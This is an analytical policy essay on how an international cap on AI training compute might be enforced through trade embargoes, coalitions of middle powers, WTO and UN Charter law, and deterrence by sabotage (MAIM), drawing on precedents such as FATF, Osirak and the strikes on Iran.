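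The Chemical Weapons Convention now has 193 members, all but Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. Its trade limits have not brought in Egypt, Israel or North Korea, which have had military reasons to stay out. The limits did not bring in Syria either, which joined in 2013 when the United States was threatening to bomb it.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989, comes closest to governing states that never agreed to its rules. It sets standards against money laundering and has about forty members, but it assesses countries all over the world. In June 2000 it published a list of fifteen uncooperative countries and territories, including Russia, the Philippines and several small islands. The Philippines passed a law against money laundering in 2001 and strengthened it in March 2003, days before the FATF's deadline for penalties. By October 2006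 every country and territory on the list, including those added later, had changed its rules enough to be removed.

The FATF now has a black list, for which it asks members to take protective measures, and a milder grey list, for which it asks only that they take the risks into account. In 2021 economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated that even grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by 7.6 per cent of its GDP on average. Private banks cause most of this reduction, because dropping customers in a listed country is often cheaper than checking them.

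Powerful states fare better. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, but by the end of 2025 it had not put Russia on its grey or black list, despite repeated requests from Ukraine. Iran and North Korea have spent years on the black list without meeting the FATF's demands.

| System | What an excluded state loses | What made the threat work | Does a compute cap share this? |
|---|---|---|---|
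| Montreal Protocol | A market for CFCs and products containing them | Most of the market was inside from the start, and substitutes were coming | Partly. Few countries supply chips, but a ban offers no substitute for a more capable model |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Trade in some industrial chemicals | Most governments valued the trade more than the weapons | Only for states that care little about building frontier AI |
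| FATF lists | Easy access to foreign banks | Banks avoid listed countries to protect themselves | Partly. Chip and cloud companies could do the same, but would lose valuable customers |

In all three systems, exclusion changed the behavior of countries that had little reason to resist. It had much less effect on governments that considered the forbidden activity essential to their security. For AI, the United States and China are probably in the second group, while a typical D might be in either.

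### A coalition against an outside state

MIRI has set out how a coalition led by the United States and China would deal with a state like D, starting with its access to hardware. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members would by default refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to non-members. Members would also need permission to sell non-members other advanced chips, so D could lose supplies for ordinary computers too.

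Members can trade chips more freely with each other, but selling chip-making equipment to another member requires the consensus of the Executive Council, because a country could otherwise join, build a chip industry and leave. The Council may also limit how many AI chips members produce each year, so that none builds up a large reserve.

Besides restricting chips, members would ban imports of AI services developed in D, partly because D's companies would have no safety costs and could undercut members' own companies. "Do-not-assist" rules would bar people and companies from member states, even when abroad, from funding, teaching, hosting or equipping forbidden research in D. A researcher who moved there to do such research would risk arrest. MIRI worries about these moves because few people can advance frontier AI, so a handful could make a big difference to D's programme. The coalition would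 pay for safer jobs for former AI developers, which would also make them more expensive for D to hire.

If D joined, it could use the coalition's supervised computing clusters for permitted work, and richer members would help pay for monitoring. But the draft does not automatically stop non-members from renting chips remotely in member states, since inspectors already watch those chips. Scher and colleagues mention a ban on remote access as a possible further step. A ban would give D more reason to join, but also more reason to build data centres that nobody inspects.

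Other proposals contain a similar embargo. In Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023), signatories withhold high-end hardware from non-signatories and offer one another technical support. Members of the "Secure Chips Agreement" in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would instead refuse to export large quantities of the best chips to any state that an international agency had not found compliant with its safeguards. D could then buy chips by accepting inspection, whether or not it signed the main treaty.

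A compliance test would also help with Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips but which most governments do not recognise as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's position under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It is not a party, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits nuclear inspectors through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. The Montreal Protocol has a comparable exception for non-parties that show they follow its rules.

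MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how countries respond to a state that seeks forbidden technology. North Korea is an awkward example because sanctions made it poorer, but it built nuclear weapons anyway. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that four countries acquired nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty or after leaving it, and they think a single superintelligence would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. If they are right about that danger, an embargo would fail even if it stopped nine countries out of ten.

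### Who holds the supply chain

An embargo on D works only if the coalition includes the countries that make the essential parts. The table lists the main ones. The first two columns largely follow MIRI, and the last describes China's domestic alternatives around the end of 2025.

| Link | Main holders | China's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | American companies, mostly Nvidia | Huawei's Ascend chips, each weaker than Nvidia's best |
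| Fabrication of processors | TSMC in Taiwan, with about 90 per cent of the most advanced production | SMIC, which makes less advanced processors at higher cost |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the smallest circuits | ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker | A prototype that had not yet produced a working chip |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States | CXMT, still behind the leaders |

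*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* lists further bottlenecks in silicon wafers, design software and precision optics. Japanese companies lead in wafers and American companies lead in design software. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors for ASML's machines.

Lithography is probably the weakest link in China's chip supply chain. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a machine that generated extreme ultraviolet light. The government wanted it to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. China was moving faster in other areas. Huawei had announced that its 2026 chips would use memory of its own design, and SMIC had found ways to make fairly advanced processors with older ASML machines. MIRI describes Chinese progress on every link as slow. How much further China had got by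 late 2026 is uncertain, but on that schedule it would still have been some years from making the most advanced chips without foreign machines.

If D is an ordinary middle-sized country, it has almost none of these links, while a coalition of the United States, China and their close allies would hold all of them. D would have to recreate several of the world's most complicated industries, so the embargo would be very effective at denying it new chips.

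Smaller states that want to act against A and B are in a different position. Suppose A is the United States and B is China. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could together cut off most of the United States' supply of new chips, though Micron would still make memory, Intel already owns some ASML machines, and TSMC has a factory in Arizona. They have less to withhold from China, which has already lost access to much of this technology and has been building replacements.

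A also has leverage over C. ASML's factory in San Diego makes the light source for its most advanced machines, and the United States claims legal control over many foreign products that contain American technology. If C stopped selling to A, A could stop C from building machines for anyone.

### Smaller states against the two leaders

A 2025 proposal nevertheless asks "middle powers", states too weak to compete seriously in the AI race, to form a coalition without waiting for either superpower. One of its authors, eva b, introduced it on the web forum LessWrong. The proposal argues that such a state's usual option is to ally with a superpower and hope that the winner of the race respects its sovereignty. An alliance would not protect the state if the winner lost control of its AI.

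The coalition would adopt an inspection system, such as the one in the MIRI draft, and press other countries to accept it. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. They would agree in advance on a series of red lines, each with its own penalty. As an outside state pursued more dangerous research, members would move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then to broad embargoes, and finally to complete economic isolation. Under the proposal, members would also have a right of self-defence in extreme cases.

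Exclusion is one of the few mechanisms that could penalize powers that agree with each other to relax a limit. If A and B raised their cap to 10^26 FLOP, the coalition's own red lines would not change, and both powers would face the same penalties. Coalition members would not have to show that anyone had broken a promise, as long as they used only unfriendly but lawful measures.

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's GDP and 20 per cent of its population. According to the proposal, middle powers could reach this without a superpower's support. The population condition is harder to meet. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have about 30 per cent of world GDP but only about 9 per cent of the people. The EU and India alone could meet both conditions, with roughly 21 per cent of GDP and 23 per cent of the population.

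But a coalition of the EU and India would control lithography without controlling advanced fabrication or memory. The Montreal Protocol counted each country's consumption of the chemicals it restricted, which measured the country's share of that market much more directly. The AI proposal could add a similar condition, such as requiring the members to include the makers of at least two essential parts of an advanced chip.

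The authors hope that each new member will then attract others by making the coalition's market larger and staying outside more expensive. Eventually either superpower could badly weaken the other by joining, and neither would want to be the one left outside. This could happen, but it assumes that one superpower would give up the AI race in order to gain an advantage over the other. It might instead offer coalition members a better deal for leaving.

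Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* also says that middle powers, including Australia, Canada and countries in Europe and Asia, should build safety frameworks because the superpowers have chosen competition. It adds that they must work closely with Silicon Valley. That may be unavoidable, since Silicon Valley has so much of the expertise, but it gives A another way to influence the middle powers.

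### Whether trade law forbids the measures

If D belongs to the WTO, it could argue that an embargo breaks both the rule against export bans and the duty to treat all members equally. A separate agreement on services might cover the ban on D's AI products, if the importing country had promised to open that market.

The coalition would rely mainly on the exception for essential security, which covers only certain circumstances, including trade in military supplies and an "emergency in international relations". The United States has long argued that each state decides for itself whether the exception applies. In 2019 a WTO panel rejected that view in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia over goods in transit, but Russia still won because its conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency.

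A panel might accept that a race to superintelligence is an emergency too. The panel would be harder to persuade if D had only trained a model slightly above 10^24 FLOP, especially since American and Chinese companies had trained larger ones before the agreement. The coalition could also cite the exception for measures necessary to protect human life, but D would dispute the danger.

Losing such a case would matter less than it once did. The WTO's appeal body stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges, so a state that loses before a panel can now appeal to a body that cannot hear the case. China filed a complaint about American chip controls in December 2022, but it did not end them. The embargo is therefore hard to challenge for the same reason the cap is hard to enforce, which is the lack of an effective court. Smaller members that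 had accepted the temporary appeal system set up by the EU and others in 2020 would still face a legal risk.

### How long the leverage lasts

An embargo gives its target a reason to make the missing goods itself. China was trying to build its own chip industry well before the United States restricted its supplies in October 2022, but the restrictions made that effort more urgent and gave Chinese chip makers a protected market. After China held back rare-earth minerals from Japan in 2010, Japan paid for mines and recycling elsewhere and reduced its dependence on China from about 90 per cent to about 60 per cent over the following decade.

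MIRI replies that the chip industry is so complex that nobody outside the existing supply chain could copy it if China belonged to the coalition. That argument is convincing for D, but it doesn't help the middle powers, whose main targets are the two states most able to afford replacements. The middle powers' leverage is greatest before they use it, because once C cuts off A, A will start paying for a substitute and will probably keep doing so even after C resumes sales.

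Governments can also weaken an embargo for money. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the American government received 25 per cent of the revenue. No treaty prevented this, but governments in a coalition would face the same temptation if each issued its own export licences. The power to grant exceptions should therefore belong to the coalition as a whole.

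Chips that D already owns are a harder problem. MIRI expects non-members' hardware to become less useful as chips break down and become obsolete. Suppose D has 10,000 H100s when the embargo begins and 10 per cent of the remaining chips fail each year. After 17 years it would still have about 1,600, enough for a 10^24 FLOP run in a week. Even if 30 per cent failed each year, it would still have that many after about five years. Ageing would stop D from competing with the largest data centres much sooner, but exceeding the cap takes far fewer chips than those data centres have.

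For the same reason, the embargo has to catch smugglers almost every time. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. D would need about 1 per cent of that number. A coalition that included China would close the main destination for smuggled chips and could police the trade much better, but it would be looking for much smaller shipments.

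Better algorithms make this worse by reducing the number of chips D needs for a dangerous model. MIRI concedes that algorithmic progress outside the coalition could, in the extreme, cancel the coalition's advantage in computing power. It expects this to take a state with few chips many years, and the do-not-assist rules are meant to slow it further. But progress is uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of about 7, equivalent to around two years of ordinary progress. If D's researchers found a similar improvement, the coalition might get little warning.

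Exclusion also works slowly. In March 1992 the UN Security Council ordered sanctions on Libya over the bombing of two airliners, and Libya did not hand over the two men accused of one of the bombings until 1999. The sanctions succeeded, and Hathaway and Shapiro count them as a good example of mandatory exclusion. But nothing irreversible happened while the Council waited. If D already has enough chips, it could finish a training run above the cap in a week, while sanctions could take years to work. An embargo therefore protects the cap mainly by keeping D from acquiring the chips.

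### Pressure on one member at a time

A large state can resist a coalition by threatening only the member that is easiest to hurt. In September 2025 the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker based in the Netherlands, because it feared the owner was moving technology abroad. Within days China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, which finished most of its chips. European car makers warned that they might have to stop production, and in November the Dutch government suspended its order. That dispute involved cheap, simple chips. A coalition embargo would expose the Netherlands to much greater pressure, because ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking equipment, earned more than a third of its 2024 revenue in China.

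The United States also lobbied the Dutch government, which then withheld permission in 2019 for ASML to send its most advanced machine to China. A government that gave way to American pressure over exports to China may also give way if a coalition against both countries relies on it to restrict exports.

The middle-power proposal tries to prevent this by having members impose each penalty together, so that the target has to spread its retaliation over all of them. But a target that can choose will concentrate its retaliation. Suppose a coalition has 25 members, each gains 10 from belonging to it, and the target can inflict harm of 100. If the target spreads the harm evenly, each member loses 4 and stays. If it directs all of the harm at the Netherlands, the Netherlands loses 100 and leaves, and the target can then move on to the next member.

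The members could solve this by compensating whoever A attacks. If 25 members share a loss of 100, each loses 4 and is still better off inside. With fewer than ten members, each member's share of the loss would be greater than its gain. Compensation therefore works best once the coalition is large, and members would have to agree on it before A made its first threat.

The proposal would delay the penalties until the coalition reaches its size threshold, in order to protect the early members. Countries could sign to show that they are serious without provoking A and B while the signatories are still too weak to influence them. But A and B would know what the signatures meant and could start applying pressure immediately. The delay also would not stop a frightened member from dropping out before the penalties began.

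The paper acknowledges that the plan depends on acting early. If the superpowers still doubt that superintelligence is close, diplomacy and trade restrictions may be enough to change their minds. Once a superpower believes it can build superintelligence soon and win a permanent advantage, it may accept enormous temporary losses. According to the paper, even complete economic isolation might then fail to stop it.

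## Sabotage and military force

Some proposals hold sabotage and military force in reserve for cases where sanctions fail or would work too slowly.

### The MIRI draft's last resort

Article XII of the draft by Scher and colleagues calls these measures "Protective Actions". A party may use them if it has credible evidence that somebody is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or imminently intends to. Except in emergencies, it must first try trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The draft then lists harsher measures:

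- cyber operations that sabotage the project
- interception or seizure of chip clusters
- military action that disables or destroys AI hardware
- physical disablement of particular facilities

The draft doesn't require a state to work through this second list in order, but each action must be necessary and proportionate.

Any party may act on its own judgement. The Executive Council can recommend an action, but a party doesn't need its permission. The acting state must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not seize territory or try to replace the government. The other parties promise not to retaliate against a proper action or treat it as aggression.

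The Council reviews each action afterwards and can call for sanctions against a state that misused the power. But if it decides these reviews by consensus, as it does amendments, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. In the companion version, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a majority of the larger Council decides.

Parties can also take protective actions against states outside the agreement. The companion version obliges every party to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against those states. It also presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. If D trained a drug-discovery model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the parties could therefore treat the training run as an attempt to build superintelligence.

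Most arms-control agreements leave the possibility of force unstated. Scher and colleagues want to state it explicitly because they think a clear threat deters better, particularly against governments that expect to benefit from superintelligence. Stating the threat also lets them set limits on the use of force.

The procedure is meant to be fast enough for states to wait for a ruling before they act. But the accused state has five days to explain itself, which leaves only two days before a week-long run ends. States would probably use the emergency exception routinely for runs at the cap.

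### Deterrence without a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states will threaten sabotage even without an agreement. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument and answer its critics. It runs roughly as follows:

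1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate its rivals and might even neutralise their nuclear weapons.
2. Its rivals could not trust a promise to use the system peacefully, and they would also suffer if the state lost control of it.
3. The rivals can watch large AI projects and damage them.
4. They will therefore threaten to sabotage any bid for dominance, and a state that expects this will hold back.

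The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) echoes mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to retaliate afterwards. Under MAIM, a state instead threatens to disable a rival's AI project before it succeeds.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a regime of this kind may arise by default and would be stable only if each side could see and sabotage the other's projects.

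The first premise is disputed. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no country gains absolute superiority at any single moment. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that China was only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal a leading model. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a lead of a few months could become overwhelming once AI systems do AI research without human help, which they call an "intelligence recursion". Nobody has yet observed a full recursion, so governments will have to judge this premise before they know whether it is true.

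MAIM also needs a recognisable line. Wildeford and Delaney point out that AI advances gradually, with no event comparable to a nuclear missile launch. Hendrycks and Khoja propose intelligence recursion as the line and argue that some ambiguity can help deterrence. A treaty cap would be a sharper line, but A might doubt that B would risk a war over a training run of 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP when companies had already trained larger models without disaster.

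### What rivals can see

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable signs of progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much as more hardware. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Conversely, if China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, Washington might mistake this for a superintelligence project and attack.

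Uncertainty also creates pressure to strike early. If A thinks B will attack at the first suspicion, A may want to disable B's forces or AI projects first. Spying makes this worse, since the agents who watch for a breakthrough can also steal it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, thinks the gap might be only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that inspections would let states set an earlier limit with a wider margin of safety.

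This answer is reasonable for projects that need enormous data centres, but much weaker for a cap of 10^24 FLOP, which a small hidden cluster could exceed.

### What sabotage can destroy

Governments have sabotaged weapons programmes. The United States and Israel reportedly created Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around early 2010. Iran replaced them within months. According to a 2015 Reuters report, the United States tried a similar attack on North Korea at about the same time and failed.

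Wildeford and Delaney expect similar problems with AI, because the target could rebuild its data centres, move the work elsewhere or put the hardware underground. Mazarr adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centres are too large and too hot to bury easily, that most AI companies have weak security, and that protecting everything would slow a racing state down and cost it money.

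A lower limit is harder to enforce by destroying chips. Suppose D has 10,000 H100s. An attack that destroyed 84 per cent of them would leave 1,600, enough to complete a training run at the cap in a week. To make the same run take a year, the attackers would have to destroy all but about 32 chips, or 99.7 per cent. An attack after D had copied the finished model would be too late.

Sabotage might also fail to deter. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, observe that a state which halts its project loses much the same thing as one whose project a rival destroys. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let success be worth *W*, let the attempt cost *c*, and let *s* be the probability that sabotage stops it. If sabotage also imposes some further harm *K*, racing is worthwhile when

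(1 − *s*)*W* − *sK* > *c*.

With *W* = 100, *c* = 10 and no further harm (*K* = 0), the state should race unless sabotage succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time. If *K* is 40, the threshold falls to about 64 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show that unreliable sabotage deters mainly through the harm that follows it, including the risk of war.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might race anyway. They think the threat would still slow it down, push it towards less dangerous methods and reveal its intentions.

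### How far a strike might escalate

The threat has to frighten the target without starting a war that neither side wants. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear review, which they read as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore decide that attacking an American data centre was riskier than accepting American dominance, in which case its threat would not be credible.

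*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that improved surveillance and computer security may make covert sabotage impossible. Deterrence would then rest on the threat of missile attacks, which the paper describes as dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and Khoja attribute most of these dangers to the race. They want governments to agree on a ladder of responses, discuss their red lines and let inspectors in, so that a crisis does not begin with an air strike. This would help, but it would require much cooperation from governments that do not trust each other.

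Mazarr proposes the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would disperse, conceal and harden its own. He argues that nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could disarm the other with a first strike, whereas MAIM depends on AI projects staying vulnerable to one. Frelinger and Mueller also favour resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), and say their strategy does not restrict the pace of AI.

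Resilience might well make war less likely, but a government that dispersed and hid its chips would make a compute cap harder to verify.

### What the UN Charter permits

Countermeasures may not involve force, even against a state that has broken the agreement. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the use and threat of force. The Charter makes exceptions only for force authorised by the Security Council and for self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

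The prohibition on threats is awkward for MAIM. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that if a use of force would be illegal, declaring a readiness to use that force is illegal too. A government that threatens to bomb a rival's data centre therefore breaks the Charter unless the bombing itself would be lawful.

Article XII of the MIRI draft relies on self-defence, but a training run is hard to describe as an armed attack. In *Nicaragua*, the Court reserved that term for the gravest uses of force. It also said that no rule limits a state's armaments unless the state has accepted one. D uses no force when it trains a model, even if the model makes D much stronger. If the model later escaped and killed people, that would be a catastrophic accident rather than an attack that anyone in D had ordered.

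Hendrycks and Khoja argue that pursuing total dominance could be considered an act of war, and that attitudes will change as governments come to understand the danger. This is a forecast about future law, as most governments still treat a large training run as ordinary business.

Imminence gives supporters of pre-emptive action a better argument. Many states accept that a government may use force to stop an attack that is about to happen. The traditional test comes from an 1837 incident in which British forces destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, insisted that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming", with no choice of means and no time to deliberate.

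Some lawyers and governments now ask instead whether this is the last opportunity to prevent an attack. By that standard, A could say that it must stop D's run before the run ends, because nobody can recall a model once D has copied it. But this looser test still assumes that somebody intends to attack. Many states reject the test because almost any government could use it to justify a preventive war. In 2004, a panel of experts appointed by the UN secretary-general accepted that states may respond to imminent attacks, but said they should take more distant dangers to the Security Council.

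If Article XII of the MIRI draft authorised an unlawful attack on D, the whole treaty could also be void, because the ban on aggression is a peremptory norm. Lawyers would avoid this result by reading the article as permitting only force that the Charter already allows, but the article should state that limit explicitly.

The table shows how the law applies to four measures if A has broken the agreement and D, which never joined, has exceeded the cap.

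| Measure | Against A | Against D |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions that break no treaty | Lawful | Lawful |
| Cyber operation that interrupts the run without physical damage | Perhaps lawful as a countermeasure | Doubtful, because D has wronged nobody |
| Seizure of a chip shipment at sea | Lawful if A agreed to it in the treaty | Usually needs the consent of the ship's flag state or a Security Council decision |
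| Air strike on a data centre | Unlawful without an armed attack or Security Council authority, though A's advance consent might arguably help | Unlawful without an armed attack or Security Council authority |

The attackers might defend the cyber operation against D by pleading necessity, which doesn't require any earlier wrong. They would have to show a grave and imminent danger that they could not avert in any other way, and D would dispute both points.

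The clearest route is through the Security Council, which can authorise force against a threat to peace even when nobody has attacked. If A and B are the United States and China, they could seek its approval to use force against D, but they could also veto any resolution authorising force against themselves.

### Osirak

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak nuclear reactor near Baghdad before Iraq had started it up. Israel claimed self-defence, saying that Iraq would have used the reactor to make bombs within a few years. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter and recognised Iraq's right to compensation but imposed no sanctions.

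The raid closed one route to a bomb, since Iraq never rebuilt the reactor, but it may have led Iraq to pursue another. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) and found that Iraq's interest in nuclear weapons had been hesitant and poorly organised before the attack. Afterwards Saddam Hussein began a secret programme to enrich uranium. By one common estimate, its staff grew from about 400 to 7,000.

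The IAEA kept inspecting Iraq's declared nuclear sites during the 1980s and did not find the secret ones. Inspectors uncovered the secret programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, when the country may have been a few years from a weapon. The length of the delay caused by Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor is therefore disputed, and the raid may have brought an Iraqi bomb closer.

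Force has sometimes worked better. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building, apparently with North Korean help, and Syria is not known to have built another. But Syria depended on one building that it could not easily replace, which is unlikely to be true of a country with several thousand chips.

### Iran

The 2025 attacks on Iran were much larger. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear and military sites the next day and also killed leading nuclear scientists. Nine days later the United States struck the nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The attacks wrecked or badly damaged the main enrichment plants and the factory that converted uranium for them.

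Estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear program varied. An early American intelligence assessment, which leaked within days, put it at a few months, while the Pentagon said one to two years. The IAEA's director thought Iran could resume some enrichment within months.

The legal reaction was weaker than in 1981, and the Security Council adopted no resolution. The United States told the Council that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel. Russia and China condemned the strikes, while the G7 affirmed Israel's right to defend itself. Many international lawyers considered the attacks unlawful because they saw no imminent Iranian attack that would justify them.

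The war disrupted inspections immediately. In early July, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and the agency withdrew its remaining inspectors. Before the war, inspectors had recorded about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Afterwards, they could no longer verify its location. A September agreement to restore inspections collapsed after the return of UN sanctions and a critical vote by the IAEA's board in November.

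The delay did not end the dispute. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, in a much wider campaign that killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. During the twelve days of fighting in June 2025, Iran had given warning of its missile attack on an American base in Qatar. This time it fired at several Gulf states and disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Amazon reported that drones had hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain, which interrupted online services in the region. It remains uncertain how much of the enriched uranium Iran can still recover.

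Data centres are vulnerable, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, but so are the civilians who depend on them. Hendrycks and Khoja also compare MAIM to the American effort to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison supports their claim that states will use force to stop a dangerous technology, but it gives much less support to their claim that the result will be stable.

MIRI's other military precedent supports the same conclusion. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for obstructing weapons inspectors. The UN had withdrawn the inspectors shortly before the bombing, and none returned for almost four years.

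### Hiding, hurrying and declaring

A threatened state may give up its project, but it may also hide it or finish it sooner. Suppose a project takes 12 months and rivals have a 10 per cent chance of stopping it each month. The project then has a 28 per cent chance of surviving. Finishing in six months raises that chance to 53 per cent, while hiding the project well enough to halve the monthly risk raises it to 54 per cent. Doing both raises it to about 74 per cent. Threats therefore give states a reason to work faster and in secret, and a state in a hurry will probably spend less time on safety.

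The threat's effect depends on its target. It could support a limit against a D that has a few known sites and cannot replace its chips, particularly if the Security Council had authorised it and D could end the danger by admitting inspectors. D would still have to believe that it would be safe once it complied. The attacks on Iran in June 2025 and February 2026 both began while Iran was negotiating with the United States, which would make that harder to believe.

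Between A and B, the threat seems more likely to weaken the limit. Each has nuclear weapons and can disperse its chips, and each would probably see the other's preparations for sabotage as a reason to disperse them. Accepting inspections would become more dangerous, since the other side could use a list of declared data centres to choose targets. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China receive every inspection report.

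India and Pakistan partly addressed this problem in 1988 by agreeing not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. Every January since 1992, they have exchanged lists of the sites the agreement protects. An AI agreement could similarly protect any data centre that its owner had declared and opened to inspectors. A and B would then have a reason to declare their chips, and only hidden clusters would remain exposed to attack.
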